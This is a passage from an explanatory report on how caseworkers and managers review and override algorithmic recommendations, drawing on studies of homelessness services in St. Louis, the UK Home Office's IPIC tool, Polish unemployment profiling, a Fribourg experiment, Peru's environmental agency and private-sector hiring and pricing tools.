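The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. No algorithm made recommendations there, so they reconstructed the usual rule from 34 facts about each household and counted departures from it. Transitional housing was the scarcer and more intensive service. When more households had recently left it, caseworkers were less likely to deny it to households that the rule would have placed there. The odds of a departure were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, but staffing or the kind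 of cases that build up over a weekend could explain that pattern equally well.

The model assumes that the caseworker recognises a real gain, so it is not evidence that officials' judgement is good. It does show that when overrides are scarce, even a caseworker with perfect judgement leaves small but real errors in some claimants' files to save overrides for others. A formal limit has this effect, and paperwork and fear of blame can too.

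### A rule for overriding

The studies support overriding a recommendation when you have relevant information that the system lacks. This includes a legal requirement or an official aim that the system does not take into account. The table applies this rule to the employment counsellor and the jobseeker rated "low chance of work".

| What the counsellor has | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong or missing input | The file omits her forklift licence | Correct it and run the system again if possible |
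| A strong fact the system never receives | She has a signed contract starting next month | Override |
| A rule or aim outside the prediction | The law entitles her to a course whatever her category | Decide on that ground and record it |
| A fact the system has already used | She is 52 | Do not count it again |
| A general impression | She seems motivated | Look for a fact behind it, or ask a colleague |

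Correcting the input is often better than overriding the result, because the system then weighs the new fact along with all the others, which people find hard to do in their heads. Swedish caseworkers could update a jobseeker's details and run the system again. When they reran it at a first meeting, the recommendation changed in about 5% of cases.

The fourth row covers the easy mistake of counting a factor twice. A counsellor who thinks "she is 52, so her chances must be even worse than this" makes this mistake if the algorithm has already used her age. He needs the list of inputs to avoid it.

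The more often the system has been right, the stronger a fact must be to justify departing from its recommendation. Suppose 40 in 100 people rated "low chance" find work within six months, so the odds are 40 to 60. If signed contracts are nine times as common among those who find work as among those who do not, a contract raises the odds to 360 to 60, a chance of about 86%. If counsellors describe people who find work as motivated only 1.2 times as often as the others, that impression raises the odds to 48 to 60, or about 44%. Counsellors won't do this sum at their desks, and the office may not have the figures. But they can ask whether the fact would be rare among people who stay unemployed, as a signed contract would be and a good impression probably would not.

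The Douglas County recordings show a weakness in the rule. Every system lacks some context, so anyone who dislikes a score can object that it leaves out facts about the family. Reviewers can test such an objection by naming the missing fact and asking whether it would have mattered if they had agreed with the score. Caseworkers who examine only the scores they dislike will find gaps only in those. Where the screen allows it, reviewers should also write down their own view and the main facts behind it before they see the recommendation.

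The rule also assumes that the recommendation deserves some weight when the reviewer has nothing to add. This is true of recommendations from a system with a good record in similar cases, but not of those from an untested system or of a language model's draft that contradicts the source document. The reviewer should correct such a draft, however often this happens. The rule still requires officials to read the file when they have no objection, because they usually discover missing information only by looking for it.

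One of the two possible mistakes may also do more harm than the other. A child protection team that investigates needlessly puts a family through an intrusive visit, but wrongly closing a report may leave a child in danger. The team can therefore reasonably investigate on weaker information when that information suggests immediate danger, provided the law allows it.

A recorded reason can help with later cases too. In Sweden, 1,164 jobseekers in the table of reasons had some work or were about to start a job. If the agency had given its system this information, caseworkers would not have had to override those recommendations one by one.

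## What it costs an official to disagree

A caseworker with good grounds for an override may still accept the recommendation, because overriding takes time and can attract a manager's attention. Swedish caseworkers, for instance, needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance. In other offices, the buttons on the screen are the first obstacle to overriding.

### Accepting and rejecting in the UK's immigration tool

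The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what its immigration enforcement staff should do next. IPIC applies fixed rules to the department's records and produces a list of cases in order of priority, each with a recommended action. Staff accept the recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not.

According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject the tool's recommendation, but not why they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group believes that both features push officials towards accepting. It spent a year requesting documents about the tool before the Home Office released partly redacted training materials.

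Officials must explain a rejection, which clearly makes rejecting more work. The effect of the time limits is harder to judge. Officials have less time to undo an acceptance than a rejection, which makes a hasty acceptance harder to correct but might also lead an unsure official to reject. Accepting also creates work later. The Home Office says in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) that nothing happens to the migrant until staff enter the action in the main casework system. That step gives staff a second chance to notice an error, if they still look at the case.

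When an official accepts a recommendation, the supervisor also has no written reasons to examine, even though there are errors to find. Privacy International writes that immigration records have shown thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

### The complaint to the regulator

On 18 August 2025 the group complained to the ICO, the data protection regulator, about IPIC and a second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. This second tool helps officials decide whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time on the tag. Officials used it for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

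Privacy International argues in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It concludes that some decisions may be solely automated, even though a person confirms them. It wants the regulator to stop the Home Office from using both tools in enforcement.

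The Home Office had told the ICO a year earlier, during the dispute over the documents, that IPIC only helps staff to prioritise cases, and that the department encourages them to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that a person reviews the recommendation whenever the department takes a decision that affects a migrant without legal status. This is slightly narrower than a promise to review every recommendation, because it does not cover those that lead to no such decision.

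The lack of a target for acceptances protects officials from having to explain a rejection rate above a set figure, but they can still be under pressure to finish cases quickly. If a manager counts finished cases, each explanation an official writes leaves less time for the next case. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs", but its article gives no figures. The share of recommendations that staff reject, and the time they spend on each, would be better evidence than either side's description of the screen.

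In the 2024 decision, the regulator accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. That case was about which documents the department had to publish, so the regulator did not test how carefully staff review the recommendations. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the regulator was investigating the new complaint, and Privacy International's page on the case lists no outcome.

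### Poland's unchanged profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different duties and different access to programmes that help people find work. Officials could change the result, but they accepted it in 99.4% of cases, according to Delobelle, Scott and colleagues in *Time to Question if We Should*. The figure comes from an October 2015 report, so it covers only the system's early years.

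Officials changed only six profiles in every thousand, although they did not think the algorithm was nearly perfect. If it had misplaced just 30 people in every thousand, those six changes would have corrected at most a fifth of the errors. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. Delobelle and colleagues cite research showing that counsellors kept profiles even when they knew them to be wrong.

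The offices were short of resources when the labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012. Unemployment had reached 13.4%, with more than two million people registered. In the previous year, fewer than 13% of registered people had received any training or similar support. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) add in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that registration gave people free public health insurance. The offices complained that this attracted people who could not or would not take a job and increased caseloads.

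The shortage of training places probably made correcting a profile less worthwhile. An official who moved a woman into a group with better access to training might only have added her to the queue for a full course.

The preprint *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the causes of weak checking into policy, organisation, profession and technology. The earlier study with Zieleńska describes the policy as ambiguous and also lists electronic surveillance among the policy causes. The local offices belonged to local government, so the ministry could influence them only through legislation and software. The software recorded every override, so an official unsure how much freedom the rules gave her knew that changing a profile would leave a trace, while an unchanged profile would look like thousands of others.

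The organisational causes included working conditions and how managers passed national policy on to staff. If a manager says that changes are for exceptional cases, staff will probably make few, even where the law allows many. The professional causes concerned how officials understood their own job. An official who sees herself as an adviser may feel more responsible for a wrong profile than one who mainly processes registrations. The technological causes were features of the software, such as what it showed and how many steps a correction took.

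This grouping matters to an employer because training addresses only part of the problem. A course on automation bias may help an official who trusts the algorithm too much, but it will do little for one who knows the profile is wrong and leaves it in place because a manager dislikes changes.

The 99.4% figure also leaves out some disagreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that officials worked around the system without openly correcting it, much as the American foster-care workers did. The people who maintain the algorithm then don't learn about the errors.

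An official who accepted a profile was not always applying the law, either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the Polish algorithm with the legislation behind it and found discrepancies that affected people's social and employment rights. These came largely from decisions that the ministry and the employment services made out of public view, although most researchers would have expected programmers to cause them. A later government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards.

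### When checking is worth an official's time

A simple calculation shows why sensible officials may stop checking. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong and d the chance that a check finds the error. Let v be the value to the official of correcting it, k the cost to her of overriding, and c the cost of the check. She pays c every time, but gains v − k only when there is an error and she finds it. Checking therefore pays her only if:

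p·d·(v − k) > c

Time is a convenient unit for all the costs. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong (p = 0.1), and a check takes 20 minutes (c = 20) and has a 50% chance of finding an error if there is one (d = 0.5). On average, the official finds one error in every 20 checks, or one per 400 minutes of checking. Checking is worthwhile to her only if correcting an error, less the cost of the override, is worth more than those 400 minutes, which are most of a working day.

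| Situation | p | d | c (minutes) | v − k must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 400 minutes |
| A more accurate system | 0.02 | 0.5 | 20 | 2,000 minutes |
| Evidence that is easier to verify | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 125 minutes |
| A quick skim | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 500 minutes |

The second row shows that a more accurate system gives officials less reason to check it, so the errors that remain are more likely to get through. The last row shows that skimming can be a worse use of time than checking properly, because it finds so little. An official may still skim so that she can say she looked at the recommendation.

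Few officials save close to 400 minutes by correcting an error. If 5% of missed errors come back as complaints, and each complaint takes the official a full day of 480 minutes, finding an error saves her 24 minutes on average. Complaints alone would justify the check only if about five in six missed errors came back.

The claimant has much more at stake. If a missed error costs a claimant £1,000 and an hour of staff time costs £30, the check costs £10 and prevents an average loss of £50. The check is clearly worthwhile for the public, but the official who does the extra work doesn't receive the benefit. Many officials check anyway because they care about the claimant or about doing the job well. This makes v larger in the formula, and an office that depends on it is relying on its staff's goodwill.

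An employer can change the result most directly by protecting the time for checking. If the 20 minutes are part of the working day and using them doesn't put the official behind on a case target, c is close to zero for her, and even a modest v is enough to make checking worthwhile, provided v is larger than k. If overriding harms her more than the correction benefits her, she will not override even when she finds an error, so a check of any length is wasted.

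An official therefore makes two decisions: whether to check a recommendation, and whether to reject it if she finds an error. A 15-minute rejection form hardly affects the first, since it raises the threshold for v only from 400 minutes to 415. By the second, she has already spent the 20 minutes on the check, so she only compares v with k. If she values the correction at ten minutes, a 15-minute form is enough to stop her. This would explain why Polish counsellors did not correct profiles they knew were wrong. An office that shortens the form without allowing time for checks will therefore probably get more overrides of obvious errors, but few of errors that take effort to find.

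The formula ignores the harm done when an official overrides a recommendation that was right, which makes checking less valuable. It also treats every case alike, although experienced officials can often tell which files are worth 20 minutes. Its largest omission is the time an official loses much later if the case goes badly after an override. Suppose one override in four has a bad outcome, and each bad outcome takes up two working days of the official's time in meetings and explanations. That adds an average of 240 minutes to k, far more than filling in any form.

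### Blame for following and blame for departing

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The operator protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

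One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A control-room light showed operators that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stayed open. Elish's cases are well-known accidents, so they show that such blame occurs but not how often. Still, a reviewer is in a very similar position. The Home Office says of IPIC that the final decision "always rests with the caseworker". That statement reassures migrants that a person is involved, but it also identifies the caseworker as the person to blame.

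Evidence from American courts seems to point the other way. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright studied judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. Arni and Körtner, in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (2026), summarise the finding as reputational cover, meaning that a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone attracts less blame if that person reoffends. The court records show only what judges decided, so the motive of avoiding blame is a plausible inference from their decisions.

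Elish and Albright can both be right, because following the system protects an official well against blame for bad luck but poorly against blame for an error that somebody can find in the file. If the counsellor confirms "low chance of work" for the 52-year-old jobseeker and she then stays unemployed for a year, nobody will ask why he agreed with the software. But if she complains that the office refused her a course, and her file turns out to contain a forklift licence that the software never counted, he looks like the person who should have noticed. Accepting is usually still the safer choice for him, because few people ever go back to the file.

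Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess have modelled what happens when departing from a recommendation is costly in itself, for instance because the decision-maker fears an audit or legal liability. Arni and Körtner express the idea as a penalty that grows with the distance between the recommended action and the action taken. A small invented example shows the effect. A counsellor thinks a jobseeker needs 10 meetings, and the software recommends 4. If he arranges x meetings, his concern about giving the wrong amount of help is (x − 10)², and each meeting above the recommendation costs him g. He chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

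(x − 10)² + g·(x − 4)

With no penalty for disagreeing, the official arranges the 10 meetings he thinks are right. When the penalty g is 4, he arranges 8, and when it is 12 or more, he arranges only the recommended 4. The penalty changes his decision but gives him no new information about the jobseeker, and his manager may wrongly conclude that he has changed his mind.

The example also suggests that small disagreements disappear first. With g = 4, the counsellor never acts on a difference of two meetings or fewer, because the penalty outweighs his concern. He still corrects larger differences, but only partly. An office that penalises overrides may therefore still see large corrections and conclude that its staff feel free to disagree, even though they have stopped making small ones.

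### Predictions and blame in Fribourg

Albright's judges received advice on what to do, but many systems give officials only a prediction. An experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg suggests that a prediction can expose officials to blame. Arni and Körtner studied 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation, job search and salary expectations. An algorithm combined the answers with official records to predict how long the person would need to find a job. Each caseworker saw the prediction, displayed on a coloured "barometer", for a randomly chosen half of their jobseekers.

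The canton wanted caseworkers to give early help to people at risk of long-term unemployment, but the caseworkers did something else. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of showing the prediction.

| Outcome | Prediction of up to 90 days | 91–180 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meeting within 30 days | +5.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| Left unemployment for a job within 3 months | +6.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
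| Left unemployment for a job within 12 months | +5.0 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

Caseworkers arranged more early meetings for people predicted to be unemployed for a short time, and more of those people found work within three months. Both effects differed significantly from those for people with medium predictions, but the effect on finding work no longer did at twelve months. Arni and Körtner write that exits also increased over twelve months, but their estimate is too uncertain to support this. Caseworkers did not clearly change how many people they sent to programmes or penalised, or how many applications they required. None of these outcomes changed noticeably for people with long predictions, whom the canton most wanted to help.

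Meetings increased most, by about 13 points, where the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment. They fell by 7 points where both the prediction and the caseworker's own guess were in the middle range. This is the best evidence that caseworkers moved effort from one group to another instead of only adding more.

Caseworkers had changed whom they met because of predictions that were less accurate than their own. The algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' guesses explained 3.3%. When it predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the actual difference was only about four days on average. Among jobseekers whose predictions stayed hidden, the "easy" cases, those with short predictions, were no more likely to find work within three months than those with medium ones.

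Arni and Körtner attribute the change to the risk of blame. Half of the performance index for Swiss employment offices depends on how quickly jobseekers return to work, measured by the number of daily benefit payments. Supervisors discuss results with caseworkers, usually without written targets. When a jobseeker stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor normally can't tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. A prediction of short unemployment removes that uncertainty, because the case was supposed to be easy.

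In their model, the supervisor expects a case to end within κ·p days. Here p is the predicted duration, not the chance of an error as before, and κ is the supervisor's tolerance. If the caseworker expects b days without extra effort, the share of that time she must cut to avoid blame is:

1 − κp/b

With a tolerance of 1.2, a prediction of 80 days gives a limit of 96. A caseworker who expects 110 days has to cut that by about 13%, perhaps by arranging an early meeting. One who expects 250 days would have to cut it by 62%, and may decide that she will miss the limit anyway. If the prediction is 250 days, the limit is 300, so a caseworker who also expects 250 doesn't need to do anything extra. The pressure is greatest when the prediction is short and the caseworker thinks it is within reach, which is consistent with the 13-point increase.

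The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because nobody measured whether supervisors saw the predictions and used them to judge staff, as the model assumes. Arni and Körtner have some evidence against one alternative, which economists call cream-skimming, where caseworkers concentrate on easy clients because they produce good results quickly. When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not arrange more meetings for people they themselves expected to find work soon.

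Alternatively, a caseworker who sees a favourable reading on an official barometer may conclude that a little help will be enough to get this person a job, and act on that conclusion without thinking about her supervisor. Arni and Körtner acknowledge that they don't know which jobseekers the caseworkers thought would benefit most from help. An experiment that showed some predictions only to the caseworker, and others to the supervisor as well, could distinguish between the two explanations.

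The caseworkers also disagreed with the project as a whole. They found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and at first most of them refused to fill it in. Refusing together carried little individual risk until supervisors issued instructions that made the questionnaire practically compulsory. After further training in September 2013, participation settled at about 90%.

If the blame explanation is right, the safest behaviour for an official depends on what the screen shows.

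| What the official sees | What a supervisor can ask after a bad outcome | The official's safest course |
|---|---|---|
| A recommended action | Why did you depart from it? | Follow it |
| A favourable prediction | Why did this easy case go badly? | Put extra effort into the case |
| An unfavourable prediction | Very little, since the case was expected to be hard | Leave the prediction as it is |

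The last row describes the employment counsellor. a rating of "low chance of work" protects him if the jobseeker is still unemployed in six months. If he learns about her forklift licence and changes the category to "medium", he assesses her more fairly but sets himself a harder standard. If she then fails to find a job, his supervisor will see a case that he had marked as promising. Entering the override may take him only a minute, but he would have this reason to avoid it even if the office removed the form.

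## How the job differs for managers

Managers deal with algorithmic recommendations in two ways. They review recommendations about whom to hire, who works on Saturday, what price to charge or which employee gets which case. They also set the targets that other people must meet when reviewing recommendations. A supervisor who asks a counsellor why an easy case went badly usually has to answer to her own superior for the whole team's results.

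### Reviewing and setting targets

Suppose that every Monday the supervisor in the employment office receives a list in which software has assigned the new jobseekers to eight counsellors. To check it properly, she would have to ask who speaks Polish, who knows the building trade and who is about to go on leave. The same morning, she sets the number of meetings each counsellor must hold that week, and her superior judges her by the total.

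If the manager gives the counsellors ten more minutes to check each category, the total falls this month. The errors they catch would have surfaced much later, as complaints against individual counsellors. She may know from her own Monday list that quick checks find little, but her target still gives her a reason to demand them from her staff.

A target can also distort how a manager hands out work. An analyst with 20 free days can finish ten cases that take two days each, or four that take five. If the manager's superiors count finished cases, she looks better assigning the ten cases, even if the four matter more to the public.

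### Case lists at Peru's environmental agency

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment in which Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested the effects of using software to assign work. The agency's legal analysts prepare penalties against companies that break environmental rules. They draft the charges, then a report on the company's reply, then the final decision. The agency must shelve the case if it does not decide within nine months of notifying the company of the charges, or twelve with an extension.

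Team leaders used to allocate cases as they saw fit, often unevenly. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, hired dozens of temporary analysts and built an algorithm to allocate the work. The algorithm shuffled the cases in each economic sector at random, split them evenly among the analysts and put those closest to their legal deadline first. It then solved what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, which asks what to pack when there is no room for everything. For each analyst, it chose the cases that maximise

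Σ vᵢxᵢ, provided that Σ tᵢxᵢ ≤ T

vᵢ is the value of finishing case i, tᵢ is its expected working time and T is the analyst's available time. xᵢ is 1 if the case goes on the list and 0 if not. The algorithm also capped the number of cases per analyst. It repeated the procedure 100 times, and the agency used the version with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year.

The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Of the analysts, 56 were randomly chosen to receive the algorithm's lists. For the other 39, the agency deleted the algorithm's lists and asked team leaders to distribute the cases, so both groups drew on the same pool. Separately, some cases displayed suggested dates for finishing each step, which analysts could ignore. The dates appeared on 35% of the cases that team leaders distributed. In the algorithm group, 34 analysts saw them on all their cases and 22 saw them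 on half.

| Change | Effect on the share of cases finished by 31 December 2023 | Approximate margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's list instead of a manager's | −5.0 points | −10.1 to +0.1 |
| Suggested dates on the case | +4.4 points | −0.3 to +9.1 |

Analysts finished 44.1% of cases on time when managers distributed the work and 37.8% when the algorithm did. Adjusting for differences between the cases and the analysts reduces the gap from 6.3 to 5 percentage points, or about 42 of the algorithm group's 833 cases. Neither gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance could easily explain the unadjusted one. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the algorithm did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

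Analysts were 5.3 percentage points more likely to finish a dated case on time than an undated one on the managers' lists, and 0.5 points more likely on the algorithm's lists, but the gap between the two lists could easily be due to chance. Analysts may also have put off undated cases to finish dated ones. In the managers' group, analysts with a larger share of dated cases finished more of their work overall. The dates may have helped them get more done, or the managers, who chose who received those cases, may have picked their best-organised staff.

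### What the team leaders knew

The formula used the same expected time for a case whoever handled it. In an invented example, a veteran needs 10 days for a complex case and 4 for a simple one, while a novice needs 25 and 5. They have 20 working days to finish two cases of each kind. If the veteran takes both complex cases and the novice both simple ones, they finish all four. If each takes one of each kind, the novice runs out of time on the complex case and they finish three.

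Team leaders appear to have directed complex cases to more experienced analysts. On their lists, an analyst with long experience of legal work was 15 percentage points more likely to receive a complex case than a less experienced colleague, against 3 points on the algorithm's lists. Nearly all of the algorithm's disadvantage came from complex cases, where it lowered timely completion by more than 9 points, compared with less than one point for other cases. This pattern is also uncertain, since it loses statistical significance in a slightly different version of the calculation.

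Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to knowledge gained by working with their staff every day, such as who writes well, who knows earlier rulings in a sector and who stays reliable under time pressure. The agency had no data on any of this. But it did have each analyst's years of experience on file and could have given them to the algorithm, so the part of the advantage that the researchers measured did not require a manager's personal knowledge. More than 60% of the analysts had joined that year, some only weeks before the lists went out, so team leaders cannot have known all of them well.

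The agency had also hoped that equal workloads would seem fairer and so raise output, but the researchers found no sign of this. Teams whose leaders distributed cases most unevenly finished more of them on time, perhaps because those leaders gave more work to faster people.

Fines and appeals did not differ clearly between the groups. This is limited reassurance about quality, because it covers only cases that got far enough for a fine or an appeal. The researchers also planned to count corrections to analysts' drafts but could not obtain the figures.

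The managers may have done better than usual because they had to consider only 39 analysts instead of all 95. More importantly for reviewers, the experiment had no group in which managers could change the algorithm's list. It measures the loss from removing the manager, so it doesn't show whether managers who receive an algorithm's recommendations override them wisely.

### Recruiters who overrule a test

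Research on overrides is less favourable to managers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the companies badly wanted people who would stay. After they introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings evidently contained useful information.

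Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each of 445 recruiters went against the test. A recruiter's exception rate is the number of pairs in which the recruiter hired one applicant and passed over another with a better colour, divided by the largest number of such pairs possible. Suppose a recruiter has five green and five yellow applicants for two jobs and hires one of each colour. The recruiter chose the yellow applicant over the four remaining greens, which makes four pairs. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so the exception rate is 40%. The average rate was 22%.

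Recruiters with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even when they chose from similar applicants. To interpret this, the researchers describe the value a recruiter sees in an applicant as:

(1 − k)·a + k·b

In this formula, a is the applicant's value to the company and b is anything else that attracts the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. The weight k runs from 0 to 1. A recruiter with k = 0 overrules the test only when she knows something the test did not capture, so her exceptions should improve her results. Since frequent exceptions were associated with worse results, many recruiters must have given weight to b.

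Besides bias, b may reflect pressure to fill posts quickly. A recruiter who has to fill ten posts by Friday may prefer an applicant rated yellow who can start on Monday, even though the company is worse off three months later. Recruiters often had targets of some kind, but the researchers had no systematic data on them and could not test whether they had this effect.

The study did not randomly assign recruiters more or less freedom, and its data did not include job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would therefore appear to have overruled the test. The researchers compared recruiters at the same location to reduce this problem. In the companies that recorded output, they found no evidence that the exceptions brought in people who left early but worked faster. The test is a questionnaire far simpler than current hiring software, so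 the size of the effect may not carry over.

These recruiters generally did not run daily operations and probably saw little of the people they hired, whereas Peru's team leaders dealt with their analysts every day. That may be why discretion seems to have helped in Peru but hurt among the recruiters.

### Overrides of stock, prices and forecasts

Retailers can test overrides more directly, by following them in some shops and ignoring them in others. A car-parts chain used a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal, based on local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. Its buyers rejected the tool's choices more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Kesavan and Kushwaha then had the chain follow the buyers' overrides in some locations. They report in *Field Experiment on the Profit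 Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) that the overrides significantly reduced profits, though the effect varied over a product's life cycle.

Managers do somewhat better with demand forecasts. Goodwin and De Baets's *Forecast value added in demand planning* combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjusting the software's forecast typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually improved it. A manager who hopes for a good quarter or fears empty shelves always has a motive to raise a forecast. She has less reason to lower one unless she knows something definite, such as the loss of a big customer, which may explain why downward changes are better.

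Some managers are also responsible for more recommendations than they can check individually. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer whose average shop can stock about 25,000 of nearly half a million parts. Only a handful of the retailer's managers are allowed to override the software's choices.

Most managers at the fashion chain Zara overrode a pricing tool's recommendations more often when they had too many to check, according to IESE Business School. Overloaded officials tend to accept recommendations, but a pricing manager has to set a price either way and may fall back on habit. A high override rate can therefore be a sign of overload, just as a high acceptance rate can.

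Zara later showed managers the revenue from their decisions in a clearer form, and those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. Managers can see the effect of a price cut in that week's sales, but caseworkers seldom learn so quickly how their decisions turned out.

### What managers say about their own tools

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Algorithmic management means using software to fully or partly automate a manager's tasks, such as scheduling shifts, tracking working time or setting targets. An OECD summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of firms in the United States use at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

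Among managers who use the tools, 28% said it was unclear who is accountable when a decision is wrong, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Yet 60% said the tools had improved their decisions, crediting better information, greater speed and more autonomy.

These answers are compatible, because a manager can value a shift plan that takes five minutes instead of an afternoon without knowing why it assigns the same man to every Sunday. But the survey records opinions, and nobody checked whether the decisions were better. Its definition is also broad enough to include simple time recording, whose logic anyone can follow. The share who cannot follow the logic may well be higher than 27% among managers who receive scores from a complex model.

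### Supervisors who enforce results they cannot change

Frontline supervisors may have less discretion than the mid-level managers in the survey. *Caught in the Loop* (Özdemir, Alizadeh, Benlian and Wiener, 2026) is about how algorithmic management takes power away from them. According to the summary of that paper in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), these supervisors are held accountable for outcomes that they can neither fully understand nor contest. The counsellor with the "low chance" category is better off because he can at least change it.

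Lee, Lee and Mutlu also interviewed 16 American workers, among them two bank branch managers who had to explain an automated system's loan refusals. Both knew of customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, and they thought the system had missed this context. The system gave them few ways to record an exception. One manager said it "kind of leaves us in the dark" about what staff need to know to help customers.

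A recruiting director in the same study could disagree with the software but had to justify doing so to colleagues. Once a recommendation appeared, he said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Crew members at chain outlets described someone who came in to check that they were following the scheduling system. One said staff complied for a while after a visit and then went back to their own ways.

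A firm can reasonably limit overrides of algorithmic recommendations when tasks depend closely on each other. A supply chain analyst told the interviewers that when people ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". For example, a supervisor who moves one delivery may cause a shortage at a site she cannot see. But a firm that limits overrides should not hold the supervisor responsible for a plan she had no power to change.

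Researchers disagree about how much power warehouse supervisors still have. *Algorithmic Management* quotes a 2018 study by Briken and Taylor, who found that at Amazon "management consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". Cheon and Erickson describe a larger role in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025). When the software shows that a worker is slow, a manager checks whether the low rate is an aberration, and the worker has to appeal to that manager.

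Both accounts may be accurate, because measuring a worker's speed and deciding what to do about it are separate powers. A supervisor who cannot change the measured speed may still decide whether a jammed conveyor excuses it. This protects the worker only if the supervisor has time to listen, and her own target may leave little time for that.

### Freedom and protection in private firms

Private managers usually have more freedom than officials to decide when to override a recommendation. The recruiters in the 15 companies could choose anyone they liked, within discrimination law. An official has to give a reason relevant to the statute she applies.

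| | Official deciding a citizen's case | Manager in a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reasons for an override | Those relevant to the law | Any lawful business reason |
| Source of the power to decide | Usually legislation | The employer, who can withdraw it |
| Deadlines | Often fixed by law | Mostly set by the firm |
| Outside scrutiny | Appeals and courts | Regulators and courts, on narrower grounds |

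Firms can also change working conditions more easily than public agencies can. If a pricing tool produces too many recommendations to check, a retailer can check fewer products or extend the sale by a week. Peru's agency had to shelve any case that missed the legal deadline.

A private manager's freedom to override recommendations is less secure than an official's because it depends on her employer. The British rule that officials may not surrender their discretion does not help a shop manager if head office removes the override button. Public-sector managers are just as exposed when they allocate work among their staff. OEFA stopped the team leaders of 56 analysts from allocating work, and a rule that protects decisions about citizens would probably not have helped those leaders.

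Managers in private companies may also worry about losing their jobs. Middle managers make up a growing share of white-collar layoffs, according to the business school IMD. As an example, IMD argues that once the American health insurer Cigna believed an algorithm could do the work, it kept people in the decision-making process only to comply with regulations. Reviewers employed for that reason are in a weak position to ask for more time per case.

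Legal protection for managers varies by country. The OECD contrasts the EU's central, rights-based rules with the mix of agency enforcement and state and local rules in the United States, where firms use the most tools. Nearly 90% of the managers surveyed said their firm had at least one safeguard of its own, such as an audit, a complaints channel or, most commonly, guidelines. Guidelines protect a manager who overrides a recommendation only if they specify who is accountable for the result, and 28% of the managers using these tools found accountability unclear.

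## What the work does to strain, skill and professional standing

Most research on reviewers examines single decisions, but an official or manager may check recommendations every working day for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 of which dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool. Much of the evidence on fatigue and skill comes from office workers, doctors and pilots, so it applies to caseworkers only indirectly.

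### Why checking is tiring

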